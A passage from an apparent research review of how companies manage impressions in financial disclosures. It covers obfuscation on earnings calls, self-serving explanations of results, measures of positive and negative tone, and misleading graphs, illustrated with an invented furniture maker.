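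This is useful evidence for the third premise, since managers seem to have known something the current figures did not show, but it doesn't rule out honest uncertainty. In the 2019 version, managers whose presentations had more unexplained complexity also gave less precise earnings forecasts. Huang and Bushee read this as consistent concealment, but a manager who is unsure about next year would show the same pattern.

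The information component is also harder to interpret here than in the 2018 study. Bushee, Gow and Taylor treated analysts' language as a sign of how complicated the business was. Bushee and Huang assume that managers with good prospects encourage more complex questions by engaging with analysts, while managers with something to hide discourage such questions. Both may be true, but if managers influence the questions, the questions are not an independent benchmark.

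The fourth premise concerns readers, who in this case are listeners. Analysts lowered their forecasts after calls with a large obfuscation component and raised them after calls with a large information component. They barely responded to the managers' overall Fog score, so they could apparently distinguish complexity that conveys information from complexity that hides it. Share prices fell within three days of a call with a large obfuscation component and did not drift further afterwards, which suggests that investors had recognised the obfuscation. Unlike analysts, investors at first missed a large information component, and prices rose only when analysts published their first reports after the call. Prices rose without delay when buy-side investors, who manage money themselves, had asked questions on the call.

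Obfuscation still affected analysts although they recognised it. After such calls, they could tell that something was wrong but not what it was or how much it would cost, and their forecasts became less accurate and differed more from one another.

These results raise Li's puzzle about what managers gain, because investors marked the shares down at once. One possible explanation is that the plain truth would have lowered the price further. A manager who knows that profit will fall by a third may prefer an evasive answer that takes 2 per cent off the share price. Testing this would require knowing how the price would have reacted to a clear answer from the same manager, which we can't observe from any call.

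### Managers writing under different goals

*Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures* (Asay, Libby and Rennekamp, 2018) reports an experiment in which experienced managers wrote disclosures about good or bad performance. The experiment directly varied how strong a motive they had to present themselves well.

The managers wrote less readable text about bad news than about good news, but only when they had a stronger motive. This counts against the view that bad news is inherently harder to explain, because the difficulty of the news doesn't depend on the writer's goals. It also counts against the obfuscation theory, because the difference arose mainly from managers making good news easier to read, and much less from them deliberately making bad news harder to read.

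Comparing the Fog index scores of loss-making and profitable companies shows only the gap between them, so it can't distinguish managers who obscure bad news from managers who polish good news. Suppose, using invented scores, that a neutral writer would score 18.0 whatever the news. Managers who obfuscate might score 18.6 on bad news and 18.0 on good news, while managers who polish good news might score 18.0 on bad news and 17.4 on good news. The gap is 0.6 in both cases, about what Li found in the management discussion.

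Writing good news unusually clearly is still impression management, since readers will absorb it more fully than the bad news. But it is not obfuscation, and it would need a different remedy, because a rule against convoluted sentences would do little about it. Managers who wrote about poor performance also presented it more favourably in ways that the Fog index doesn't capture well. They wrote more about the future, gave more causal explanations, and used more passive voice and fewer personal pronouns.

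The experiment provides the best evidence on motive, but a team and its lawyers write an annual report, so one manager's wording may not remain in the final version.

### Complexity as a signal

Economists have also asked what a rational manager would do if investors knew that complex language can serve either purpose. In the model in Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a manager has private news about the company's value and must disclose something. Some investors are sophisticated and can understand complex text, while the rest understand only simple text. All of them can see whether a disclosure is complex. The manager has three options:

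- A simple disclosure, which everyone understands but which leaves out detail.
- A complex informative disclosure, which tells sophisticated investors more than a simple one would and tells the others nothing.
- An obfuscated disclosure, which is equally complex but contains little information. Only sophisticated investors can tell that it is padding.

The manager of a company developing a new technology can give a broad projection, explain the engineering in full, or obscure the subject with irrelevant technical detail.

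Aghamolla and Smith focus on the case where complex informative text tells the average investor more than simple text does. In this case, a manager with very good news chooses complex informative text to get the strongest reaction from investors, while one with very bad news obfuscates to get the weakest. A manager with moderately bad news would also like to soften the reaction, but she uses simple text because investors would suspect that her news was very bad if she obfuscated.

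If this reasoning continued, the obfuscating manager with the least bad news would switch to simple text, then the next one would, until only the manager with the worst news still used complex text. Aghamolla and Smith prevent this by assuming that some managers cannot choose their format, for instance because regulation dictates how they must describe a transaction. Investors who see complex text therefore cannot be sure why it is complex.

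The model therefore predicts a U-shape, with complex text at both extremes and simple text in the middle. In one of the model's two possible outcomes, simple text tends to carry moderately bad news, and investors respond better to complex text on average. In the other, simple text tends to carry moderately good news, and complexity lowers the share price on average.

To test the prediction, Aghamolla and Smith sorted company quarters from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement. Complexity was highest in the groups with the largest price falls and the largest rises, on four different measures. This U-shape was very shallow, as average Fog varied by only about 0.15 between the groups. It was stronger at companies with more institutional shareholders, who should be able to understand technical text.

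This can be reconciled with the finding by Lo and colleagues that text was hard to read at companies with very small earnings increases, because the news in the model is what the manager knows. A manager who has turned $1.95 into $2.01 knows that the company did worse than it reported, and in the model she has a reason to obfuscate if the hidden news is bad enough. The model may also explain why simple comparisons of good and bad years find such small differences in Fog. If companies with excellent news write complex text too, a straight line fitted to the data will miss much of the pattern.

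### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test for obfuscation would first need a benchmark for how complex the text had to be, set by someone who knows the facts and has no reason to hide them. Analysts' questions on conference calls come close to providing one. Annual reports have nothing comparable, so the evidence that they obfuscate is weaker, even though researchers have studied them for longer.

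The test would also need evidence of what managers knew when they wrote. Later earnings are a reasonable substitute, but managers' private forecasts from the time would be better, because researchers could use them to distinguish concealment from uncertainty. Outside the laboratory, researchers would have to find events that change managers' reasons to hide bad news without changing the news itself. They would also need to compare both good and bad news with neutral text, since Asay and colleagues found most of the effect in good news, which few studies had examined.

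Finally, researchers need to test what readers understood. Liquidity and forecast errors measure this only indirectly, since many other things also affect them. A more direct method would be to rewrite a company's text in plain language with the same facts, give the original and the rewrite to different groups of readers, and compare the conclusions they reach.

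## How companies explain good and bad results

In the experiment by Asay and colleagues, managers who wrote about poor performance gave more causal explanations. Explanations are easier to check than sentence length because they make claims that can be wrong. For example, if a company blames a fall in profit on a wet spring, readers can look up the rainfall.

Researchers look for self-serving attribution, in which a company credits good results to its own actions and blames bad results on outside causes. The idea comes from social psychology. Accounting researchers call the credit-taking explanations "entitlements" or enhancing attributions, and the blame-shifting ones "excuses" or defensive attributions.

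### Coding a letter

To measure the slant, a coder picks out every statement in a letter that gives a cause for a result. The coder marks the result as good or bad, and the cause as internal (something the company did) or external (something that happened to it). Here is an invented letter from a furniture maker:

> Sales rose because customers liked our new range, and our cost programme lifted margins in the north. Thanks to our sales team, we won two national retailers. A weaker pound helped exports. Profit nevertheless fell, owing to higher timber prices. A wet spring cut orders for garden furniture, a strike at the port delayed deliveries, and rising interest rates added to our finance costs. We also lost some orders because we printed the catalogue late. We employ 412 people.

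The last sentence gives no cause, so the coder skips it. The rest contains nine causal statements:

| | Internal cause | External cause | Share internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Bad result | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The company takes credit for 75 per cent of its good results but accepts responsibility for 20 per cent of its bad ones.

One letter is too little evidence. A second coder might attribute the new range's strong sales to changing tastes, an external cause, which would cut the gap to 30 points. The gap could also be due to chance, since randomly assigning the four internal causes among the nine results would produce a table at least this favourable to the company one time in six. Researchers therefore pool the statements of many companies.

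### What the studies of letters found

*Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) found the self-serving pattern in letters to shareholders. *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) repeated the study on letters from 208 annual reports published in Singapore in 1985 and 1994, and found the same general pattern.

Staw, McKechnie and Puffer studied 81 American shareholder letters in 1983 and found that self-serving attributions were associated with improvements in the share price. Merkl-Davies and Brennan describe this as evidence that the tactic works, though investors may have been reacting to real achievements.

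In the third founding study, published in 1984, Salancik and Meindl compared the reasons that chief executives gave in annual reports over 18 years, at companies with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable companies claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more than managers of the stable ones did, and seemed reluctant to blame events beyond their control. Salancik and Meindl argued that these managers had little real control over results and wanted to appear to have it. If so, a letter that accepts blame can also be impression management, and the two-by-two table would not show it.

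Clatworthy and Jones (2003) found the usual pattern in the chairman's reports of 100 UK companies. Managers credited themselves with good outcomes and blamed circumstances for bad ones, whether the company's results were improving or declining. Hooghiemstra (2001) studied 60 American and Japanese letters and found the pattern at both profitable and unprofitable US companies. Merkl-Davies and Brennan's review gives contradictory accounts of whether the Japanese executives also took credit for successes.

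Walter Aerts found a subtler difference in the directors' reports of 50 Belgian companies in 1994. The directors explained good results in plain terms of cause and effect, but explained bad results in accounting terminology. To invent an example, a company might write "Our new plant in Ghent raised profit" after a good year and "The result reflects higher depreciation and additions to provisions" after a bad one. The second sentence is true of almost any fall in profit and doesn't explain why it happened. It also doesn't attribute the result to anyone's actions, so the coder has no internal or external cause to mark. A company can therefore avoid responsibility without blaming anyone, and a count of excuses will miss it.

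In a 2001 follow-up study of 22 companies, Aerts found that their explanations stayed much the same over time. Companies that claimed a lot of credit went on claiming it when performance changed. In his 2005 study of 167 directors' reports, self-serving tendencies depended on the context and on the kind of accounting effect the directors were explaining.

### Persuasion, honest bias or the truth

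A lopsided table has at least three possible explanations. One is that managers may be trying to persuade investors that good results will last and bad ones won't. Staw and colleagues found share sales after slanted letters, which supports this explanation.

Managers may also believe what they write. They make plans that they expect to succeed, so they credit the plan when profit rises and look for whatever interfered with it when profit falls. Psychologists call this the informational explanation, in contrast to the motivational one. Tsang concluded that Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly support either, while his own data from Singapore supported the informational one. *Impression management and retrospective sense‐making in corporate narratives*, a study of the chairmen's statements of 93 UK listed companies, also gives some support to a milder view of managers. It found that companies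 did not use the statements to create an impression at odds with the annual report as a whole. But the same managers are responsible for much of the annual report, so its agreement with the statements is a fairly weak test of honesty.

The third possibility is that the explanations are accurate. If managers are good at raising profit, most of what they do will help, and much of what goes wrong will have outside causes. An honest letter from a well-run company would then also credit management for most good results and blame outside causes for many bad ones, and the coding could not distinguish it from a slanted letter.

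An airline that blamed its losses on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 would have been telling the truth, even though its explanation falls in the "bad result, external cause" cell of the table. Molly Mercer, an accounting researcher, told Emory University (2004) that blaming the attacks was credible for airlines and the tourism industry, but that for some other companies it "didn't really make sense". Michael Kimbrough similarly said in *Cutting Through the Spin* (2014), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, that many companies blamed the attacks for missed earnings even when the attacks had played no part in the decline.

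Even an airline that blamed its 2001 loss on the September 11 attacks could be naming a real cause and overstating its effect. Suppose that in August the airline was already heading for a loss of $200 million for the year, and that it ended the year with a loss of $500 million. If its chairman wrote that the attacks caused the loss, he would overstate their effect by $200 million. To detect this, a reader needs to know how much of the loss the attacks caused, and the obvious place to look is the results of other airlines.

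### Explanations attached to forecasts

In 2000, Stephen Baginski, John Hassell and William Hillison took the more charitable view, that of the incremental information school. They studied 2,085 managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings, some with reasons and some without. Managers gave reasons more often when the forecast was bad news, and the reasons made the forecasts more precise or more credible.

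A 2004 follow-up, with Kimbrough in place of Hillison, covered 951 forecasts. Share prices moved further when a forecast came with a reason, and the reactions were more negative. This fits better with the idea that reasons make forecasts easier to believe, including bad ones, than with the idea that excuses soothe investors, which should make prices fall by less.

However, the two studies do not fully test self-serving attribution. Merkl-Davies and Brennan point out that Baginski and his co-authors classified causes as internal or external without linking them to good or bad outcomes. Their results therefore show that investors use explanations, but leave open whether the slanted ones are true.

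### Testing whether an excuse is plausible

Barton and Mercer (2005), in *To blame or not to blame*, ran an experiment on how 124 financial analysts responded when a company blamed poor results on temporary outside factors. When analysts found the explanation plausible, they forecast higher earnings and valued the shares more highly than when the company gave no explanation, but they forecast lower earnings than with no explanation if they found it implausible.

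The experiment shows that plausibility matters to analysts, but not how anyone should judge it for a real company. Kimbrough and Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, proposed two checks that use only public data:

- How many other companies in the industry also reported bad news?
- How closely do the company's earnings normally move with those of its industry and the market? They call this commonality.

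The furniture maker's excuse about timber prices is plausible if most other furniture makers also disappointed investors that quarter and its profits have usually risen and fallen with theirs. It probably isn't plausible if its rivals did well, or if its profits have always moved independently of theirs. A company's claim to credit for good results is more convincing if its profits don't usually move with its rivals', and also if those rivals are struggling, because its managers are then more likely to be the cause.

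Kimbrough and Wang applied the checks to press releases from 94 randomly chosen companies between 1999 and 2005. The releases covered 1,790 company quarters, and in 1,023 of them, or 57 per cent, the company made at least one self-serving attribution. They then looked at the share price over the three days around each announcement, controlling for company size, volatility and other influences. Accounting Today's *investors prove wise at judging self serving earnings explanations* gives the average returns for companies whose earnings had surprised investors by an average amount:

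| Earnings surprise and explanation | Most plausible | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Good, company takes credit | +4.77% | −0.79% |
| Bad, company blames outside causes | −1.42% | −5.11% |

A company with good news gained nothing on average if it implausibly claimed credit for it. Kimbrough and Wang also checked whether investors were right to make this distinction, and found that the plausibility measures corresponded to how long the earnings surprises lasted. This result matters more than the returns because it means the two measures give some indication of whether an explanation is true, as well as whether the market accepts it.

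The first check can reject a true explanation when an outside event hits only one company. If a flood closes one furniture factory, rivals will report normal profits, and the owner's explanation will fail the check. The checks also give only a rough idea, from rivals' results, of how much of a loss a real cause explains.

The companies that made the less plausible claims were larger, had more analysts following them and were more likely to have insiders trading around the announcement. The insiders' trading again suggests that managers were trying to persuade investors more than making honest mistakes. Investors see through these claims, but Kimbrough and Wang say managers may make them anyway because they think there is a chance of success.

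### Counting excuses by computer

All these researchers relied on people to read the text, so most of their samples were small. Gong, Hao and Wang (2024), in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, used software on 38,889 management discussion sections from 10-Ks filed between 1996 and 2019. They first read 500 of them by hand and found that the outside causes managers cited most often were the economy and the industry. The software then counted the places where a causal phrase, such as "due to" or "attributable to", appeared in the same sentence as a word for one of those causes, or in the next sentence.

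They were rare, averaging 4.76 per 1,000 sentences, or fewer than two in a management discussion of average length. Companies with rising earnings had about one fewer per 1,000 sentences, or a fifth less, than those with falling earnings, after allowing for permanent differences between companies. This supports the older studies with a far larger sample.

Gong and colleagues then tried to separate true excuses from false ones, with a method much like the one Bushee, Gow and Taylor used for complex language on earnings calls. For each industry and year, they predicted how often a company would cite outside causes:

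external attributions = a + b × link with GDP + c × link with industry revenue + d × length + e × size + residual

The two links are the correlations between changes in the company's revenue and changes in US output or in its rivals' revenue. Gong and colleagues call the predicted part credible and the residual strategic. If a company blames the economy when its sales have never followed the economy, that blame counts as strategic.

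Both parts were larger when earnings fell. By their estimates, about a quarter of the extra blame was credible and three quarters was strategic. The split is rough because the residual also contains noise.

Gong and colleagues fitted the equation separately for each industry and year, so its predictions include whatever is typical of that industry in that year. Blame placed on an industry-wide shock is therefore correctly counted as credible, but so is any exaggeration of the shock that all the companies share. The equation also explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in blame within a typical industry and year.

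Their software did not mark results as good or bad, so it cannot fill in the two-by-two table. A language model could in principle mark both results and causes in samples just as large. Human coders would still have to check its decisions, and they may disagree among themselves about cases like the new furniture range.

### Who believes the excuses

Gong and colleagues found that share prices reacted more strongly to a change in earnings when the 10-K contained more credible external attributions. Strategic ones made no significant difference. At companies with a history of strategic excuses, even credible attributions had no effect, much as one would expect if investors remember which companies have misled them.

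The stronger reaction seems to conflict with Kimbrough and Wang, who found that plausible excuses reduced the penalty for bad news. The results may differ because some outside causes last longer than others. Investors can discount a bad quarter caused by a port strike because the strike will end, but a company that depends heavily on the economy will go on depending on it, so its current results are a better guide to its future.

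Investors may also react more slowly than the three-day returns imply. *Executives Blaming External Factors and Market Reactions*, a study of earnings calls, found that sentences blaming the economy or the industry predicted lower returns in later quarters, disappointing earnings and analyst downgrades. The lower returns did not reverse. If investors had understood the excuses at once, the price would have adjusted during the call, and the excuses would not have predicted later returns.

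Managers may also make excuses that investors discount because those excuses work better on boards of directors. In 12,803 company-years with pay data, Gong and colleagues found that chief executives' cash pay depended less on earnings when strategic attributions increased, while credible attributions had no such effect. The statistical evidence is modest, but the study of earnings calls similarly found that blaming outside causes weakened the link between executives' performance and their departure.

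### Companies that accept blame

In 2004, Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens looked at 294 annual reports and found that companies that attributed bad events to causes within their control had higher share prices a year later. Lee's explanation, in Business Journal Daily's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*, is that claiming responsibility makes a company look more in control. Salancik and Meindl thought managers of unstable companies were trying to create the same impression.

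The association does not show that admitting to a problem raises the share price. Managers who already know how to fix a problem can admit to it more easily than those who don't, and their companies would probably have recovered anyway.

*Poor performance and the value of corporate honesty* (2015) compared companies that publicly blamed themselves for poor results with companies that blamed outside factors. The first group began to perform better after the announcement, while the second stayed weak. Companies that blamed themselves also gave more detail about the source of the problem, which suggests that they understood it better.

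Both groups had performed poorly for company-specific reasons beforehand, and the study concludes that those blaming outside factors were not being truthful. That goes a little too far, because an outside event such as a flood at one factory would also look company-specific. Leaders may also believe an excuse that is untrue. Ferris, discussing the research in Carrier Management (2015), listed fear of litigation as a possible motive, but also cited leaders' inability to see their own shortcomings.

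Of the companies that blamed outside factors, 44 per cent replaced their chief executive in the following year, compared with 32 per cent of those that accepted responsibility. The companies that made excuses also went on performing badly, and their boards may have dismissed the chief executive for that, so the difference does not necessarily contradict the evidence that excuses protect executives.

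## Tone that is more positive than the results justify

When a company calls a poor quarter "solid", readers have no outside fact to check, whereas they could check a claim that a port strike caused the poor results. Researchers study this kind of language by counting the positive and negative words in a report and testing whether the balance, which they call tone, is more favourable than the company's results justify.

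### Counting positive and negative words

The usual formula is:

tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ total words

Suppose a furniture maker writes, "We achieved a profitable year and improved deliveries, despite a loss on the sale of our old factory in Leeds." The sentence has 20 words. "Achieved", "profitable" and "improved" are positive and "loss" is negative, so its tone is (3 − 1) ÷ 20, or 0.10. Whole documents score much closer to zero, because most words are neither positive nor negative.

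Measurements of tone depend on the word list used. Finance researchers first used a list that Harvard researchers had built for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, checked it against 50,115 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 and judged that 73.8 per cent of the words it counted as negative were not normally negative in a financial document. For example, in the invented sentence "The vice president for foreign tax told the board about capital costs", the Harvard list marks six of the twelve words (vice, foreign, tax, board, capital and costs) as negative.

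Some of these errors only add noise, but others make the reports of whole industries look more negative than they are. In the 1999 10-K of Coeur d'Alene Mines, the word "mine" made up over a quarter of the Harvard negative count. "Cancer" was among the ten most common negative words in drug companies' reports, presumably because the companies were describing what their products treat.

Loughran and McDonald built their own lists of 2,337 negative and 353 positive words from those that appeared in at least 5 per cent of the 10-Ks. About half of the negative words, including "restated", "litigation" and "felony", were not on the expanded Harvard list. When they sorted companies by the proportion of negative words in their 10-Ks, they found no pattern in share returns around the filing date using the Harvard list, but clearly lower returns for the more negative reports using the new list. The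 73.8 per cent figure rests on their judgement of what each word usually means, but the returns are independent evidence that the judgement was good.

Positive words are still a problem because companies often negate them to report bad news, as in "did not benefit". They hardly ever report good news by negating a negative word. Loughran and McDonald's program therefore does not count a word as positive if "not", "never" or a similar word appears among the three words before it. The program still does not recognize "losses narrowed" as good news.

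### Expected tone and abnormal tone

A company that has had a good year should sound positive, so a high score for positive tone is not evidence of slant. In *Tone Management*, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014) estimated the tone they would expect from a company's circumstances and treated the rest as abnormal. They used Loughran and McDonald's word lists on 14,475 annual earnings press releases from 1997 to 2007. Bushee, Gow and Taylor later took much the same approach to complex language on earnings calls.

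Seven of the 13 variables in their regression were significantly related to tone, and the table applies those seven to the furniture maker. Tone is measured in net positive words per 1,000 and averaged 4.3.

| Variable | Coefficient | Average company | Furniture maker | Effect on expected tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings ÷ assets | +1.1 | near 0 | 0.06 | +0.1 |
| Made a loss (1 = yes, 0 = no) | −1.3 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.4 |
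| Earnings minus analysts' forecast, ÷ share price | +0.8 | near 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of market value in $ million | −0.2 | 6.30 | 6.91 | −0.1 |
| Book value ÷ market value | −1.3 | 0.57 | 0.80 | −0.3 |
| Volatility of share returns | +69.0 | 0.034 | 0.020 | −1.0 |
| Logarithm of (1 + number of business segments) | −0.6 | 1.14 | 1.61 | −0.3 |

The other six variables are the share return over the year, the volatility of earnings, the company's age, the number of regions it operates in, the change in earnings, and analysts' forecast for the next year. Suppose the furniture maker is average on all of these, so they don't affect its expected tone. It is worth $1 billion, has four business segments and earned exactly what analysts forecast. Its expected tone is 4.3 − 1.2 = 3.1, mostly because its share price is unusually steady.

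The company then issues a press release of 2,000 words, not counting numbers, with 32 positive words and 12 negative ones. The release's actual tone is (32 − 12) ÷ 2,000, or 10.0 per 1,000 words. Abnormal tone is the difference, 10.0 − 3.1 = 6.9, about one standard deviation above the average of zero.

The model explains only 4.4 per cent of the variation in tone, so nearly all the differences in tone between companies' press releases count as abnormal, whatever their cause. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor fit partly to the freedom companies have in writing press releases, and deliberately left out variables that might reflect a motive to slant the tone.

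### What followed unusually positive press releases

Companies that used abnormally positive language later had worse results than their figures alone implied. Their results should have been better if the language conveyed good news that the accounts could not yet show. For each standard deviation of abnormal tone, earnings were lower by 0.20 per cent of the company's assets in the next year, 0.27 per cent after two years and 0.41 per cent after three. The last figure is about a ninth of the median company's earnings. Operating cash flow was also lower in all three years.

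Huang and colleagues then looked at events that give managers a reason to influence the share price. The table shows how the odds of each event changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in abnormal tone.

| Event | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Earnings just matched or beat last year's | +9.2% |
| Earnings just matched or beat analysts' forecast | +7.3% |
| Company restated its accounts for irregularities within two years | +11.3% |
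| Company issued a large amount of new shares in the next year | +9% |
| Company made a large acquisition in the next year | +10% |
| Chief executive received a large option grant in the same year | −9.1% |
| Chief executive received a large option grant in the next year | −8.2% |

A company that is about to sell shares, or pay for an acquisition with them, gains from a high share price. But an executive who is about to receive stock options gains from a low one, because options let the executive buy shares later, often at the price on the day of the grant. The press releases were more negative in tone than expected around large option grants.

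Over the three days around the announcement, shares in companies with the most positive abnormal tone gained about 0.6 per cent relative to shares in those with the least positive. They then lost 2.1 per cent relative to the same group over the next quarter, and 3.8 per cent over two quarters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the language misled investors until later news corrected them.

That account explains the direction of the returns better than their size. If the press release had inflated the price by 0.6 per cent, the correction should have been about the same size, but it was six times as large. The shares may have been overpriced before the announcement, or abnormal tone may be correlated with something else that predicts poor returns.

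The results also depend somewhat on the word list. With a list that Elaine Henry compiled for earnings press releases, abnormal tone no longer significantly predicted earnings or cash flow in any of the three years. With the Harvard list, stripped of accounting terms, abnormal tone still predicted both, but the share price results were no longer significant. Huang and colleagues reply, fairly, that even a zero relation counts against the view that abnormal tone informs investors. But a zero relation is much weaker evidence than a negative one that abnormal tone misleads them.

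### Evidence that tone informs

Davis, Piger and Sedor (2012) had found the opposite in about 24,000 earnings press releases issued between 1998 and 2003. Companies that used more optimistic language performed better afterwards, and those that used more pessimistic language performed worse. Share prices responded to both kinds of language, even after allowing for the earnings surprise. The researchers concluded that managers used tone to give investors credible information.

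The tone scores came from Diction, a general-purpose text-analysis program. Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, estimated that about 83 per cent of the optimistic words and 70 per cent of the pessimistic words that Diction finds in 10-Ks are probably misclassified. Diction counts "respect", "security" and "power" as optimistic, and "not" and "no" make up over 45 per cent of its pessimistic count. Diction is therefore a poor measure of tone, but random errors of this kind would normally hide a relation between tone and later performance rather than create one.

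Henry's 2008 study found that share prices responded to the tone of press releases, but an immediate response can't show whether the tone informed investors or misled them.

The largest body of evidence comes from earnings calls. *When Managers Change Their Tone, Analysts and Investors Change Their Tune* (Druz, Petzev and colleagues, 2020) examined about 100,000 calls from 2003 to 2016. It compared each company's tone with its tone a quarter earlier, which removes the effect of managers who always sound cheerful and of words that the word list used to measure tone always misclassifies for that company. It also controlled for changes in the tone of the press release and of analysts' questions, so the results concern what the managers' speech added.

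When managers' tone became more negative, earnings in the next quarter tended to be lower and analysts disagreed more in their forecasts. The relation with earnings was small but very consistent. When the tone of the prepared presentation was one standard deviation more negative, the earnings change was about 0.03 standard deviations lower. Shifts to a more positive tone were almost unrelated to later earnings.

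Druz and colleagues had expected this asymmetry because managers prefer to sound positive and sound worse only when they have real bad news. On average, managers used clearly more positive than negative words in both their presentations and their answers, while the analysts questioning them used more negative words.

Analysts and investors reacted in the right direction, but not enough. A one-standard-deviation increase in the negativity of the presentation was associated with a cut of about 1.9 per cent in analysts' earnings forecast for the next quarter, but the forecast was still too high on average. Share prices kept drifting in the same direction after the call. Trading on these changes in negativity earned about 0.3 per cent a month after adjusting for risk. This is the opposite of the pattern in the press releases that Huang and colleagues studied, where the price moved at first and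 then reversed.

### How both sets of findings can hold

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the earlier studies measured total tone, or changes in it, which mixes informative and strategic language. In their data, the expected part of tone predicted higher earnings and cash flow in the next year, while the abnormal part predicted lower earnings and cash flow. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if the expected part accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation, then most of what Davis and colleagues called optimism would count as abnormal tone in Huang and colleagues' model. Druz and colleagues also measured abnormal tone in their calls, using the residual from a regression on past tone and company characteristics, and got results similar to those from changes in tone.

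The samples differ too. Davis and colleagues used quarterly press releases from one newswire, while Huang and colleagues used annual ones from two newswires and covered almost twice as many companies. Calls are also partly unscripted, and analysts can challenge an overly positive answer during the call.

A better explanation may be that negative words are more believable than positive ones, because sounding gloomy hurts a manager and praise carries little risk. If so, negative language would inform readers in most settings, and positive language would mislead them in some. Huang and colleagues did not test this, because they combined the two kinds of words in one score. The effect they found could therefore have come from unusually rosy releases followed by poor results or from unusually gloomy ones followed by good results, and the latter would contradict this explanation.

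### What else the residual contains

Abnormal tone is the part of a document's tone that the 13 variables don't explain. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect managers' private information, honest but mistaken expectations, or noise, as well as deliberate slant.

If managers wrote more positively because they privately knew of good news, results would then improve. The measured relation between the residual and later results was negative, so private good news can't be most of the residual in this sample. The same reasoning applies to ability. Luo and Zhou (2017), in *Managerial ability, tone of earnings announcements, and market reaction*, found that more able management teams use a more positive tone. Ability is not among the 13 variables, so the residual must reflect some of it, but one would expect able managers to have better results later, not worse.

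A fixed house style is also an unlikely explanation, because abnormal tone hardly carried over from one year to the next within the same company. Errors in the model are harder to rule out. A furniture maker might have a record year because of a single order from a hotel chain, write a glowing press release, and then earn less the next year without that order. The regression controls for the level of earnings and the change in them, which removes some of this effect but not necessarily all. Huang and colleagues also compared abnormal tone with 16 company characteristics and found that research spending had the closest link. Their results were similar after they controlled for research spending.

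Overconfidence is a more serious rival explanation. A chief executive who believed the rosy press releases would be disappointed later, and might also make acquisitions and issue shares to pay for expansion, so these events don't distinguish self-deception from spin. The option grants could, because an overconfident executive has no obvious reason to turn gloomy just before receiving them. But the option-grant result is one of the less secure ones. It was significant when tested alone, but not when Huang and colleagues tested all the events together, and they did not have the grant dates.

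The restatements are better evidence of intent because they involved accounting irregularities rather than innocent mistakes. Even so, investor relations professionals told Huang and colleagues that their own staff draft the release with input from the finance and legal teams, and the chief executive then approves it.

### British companies early and late in the year

Companies publish annual press releases when the new year has barely begun, so nobody can yet refute an optimistic outlook. Rahman (2017), in *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements*, asked whether tone becomes more honest as the year goes on. Listed UK companies had to publish these statements, which are short trading updates, in the first and third quarters during the period studied. Managers could largely decide what to put in them.

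Rahman read 1,032 of these statements from 2008 to 2013, marked each sentence or similar unit as positive, neutral or negative, and calculated abnormal tone with Huang and colleagues' model. In the third quarter, more positive abnormal tone predicted higher year-end earnings and cash flow. In the first quarter, it was unrelated to year-end earnings and only weakly related to cash flow. Share prices rose with abnormal tone in both quarters and did not reverse over the next two months.

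*Discretionary Tone, Annual Earnings and Market Returns* (Rahman, 2019), a later version of the study, reports that the third-quarter link with earnings came mainly from negative wording. This supports the idea that negative language is more informative than positive language.

Rahman (2019) gives two reasons for the difference between quarters. Investors can more easily expose a false claim late in the year, and companies that adjust their accounts at the year-end have less need to adjust their language. The American data give little support to the second reason, because Huang and colleagues found that companies adjusted both together slightly more often than chance would suggest. A simpler explanation is that by the third quarter managers already know most of the year's results, so even a careless summary would predict them fairly well.

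The first-quarter statements are more comparable to annual press releases, and they did not predict worse results either. Timing alone therefore doesn't explain why Huang and colleagues found misleading language and Rahman did not. Another difference is that Rahman mostly predicted results a few months away, while Huang and colleagues predicted them up to three years ahead.

### Reading sentences instead of words

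Rahman read the statements himself, so he could separate forecasts of the whole company's earnings from remarks about past sales. The tone of these forecasts alone explained future earnings and share returns considerably better than the tone of the whole document. A word count gives a positive word the same weight whether it describes expected profit or something minor, such as staff facilities.

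Hand coding is practical for documents of one or two pages, but not for thousands of 10-Ks. In 2010, Feng Li used a statistical program trained on hand-labelled sentences to classify the tone of forward-looking sentences in the management discussion sections of annual and quarterly reports. The average tone of those sentences was positively associated with later earnings. Newer classifiers, built on language models, account for how words in a sentence relate to each other, so they can in principle distinguish "losses narrowed" from "losses widened". They should measure tone with less error, but researchers still have to decide what tone the facts justified.

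Press coverage might help with that decision, because journalists describe the same results on the same day and have less reason to flatter the company. *Media abnormal tone, earnings announcements* (2021) found that the abnormal tone of media articles about large US companies was related to abnormal share returns. It also found that the articles added information beyond the press releases and calls, so journalists were evidently not just repeating the companies' wording. Finding out whether they also tone down the companies' optimism would require comparing each press release with the articles written about it.

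## Selective and distorted graphs

Companies also present their results in graphs, which readers take in faster than text and remember more easily. Researchers have studied graphs much less than text. Fewer than a quarter of the 86 empirical studies that Ramassa and colleagues reviewed looked at visual elements of any kind.

Suppose the furniture maker's sales rose from £100 million to £110 million last year, while its profits over the past five years were £12 million, £9 million, £6 million, £7 million and £8 million. Its managers could use graphs to improve on these results in three ways:

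- They could graph sales and leave profit in the tables. Researchers call this selectivity.
- They could graph profit for the last three years only. The bars would rise steadily, although profit is a third lower than it was at the start of the five years.
- They could draw the second sales bar 50 per cent taller than the first, although sales rose only 10 per cent. This is measurement distortion.

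A selective graph, unlike a distorted one, is drawn correctly. The text of Enron's letter was selective in the same way as the three-year profit graph, because it measured earnings growth from the low point of 1997.

### Two indices of distortion

The statistician Edward Tufte proposed in 1983 that the size of anything drawn in a graph should be directly proportional to the number it represents. Accounting researchers turned this rule into the graph discrepancy index (GDI):

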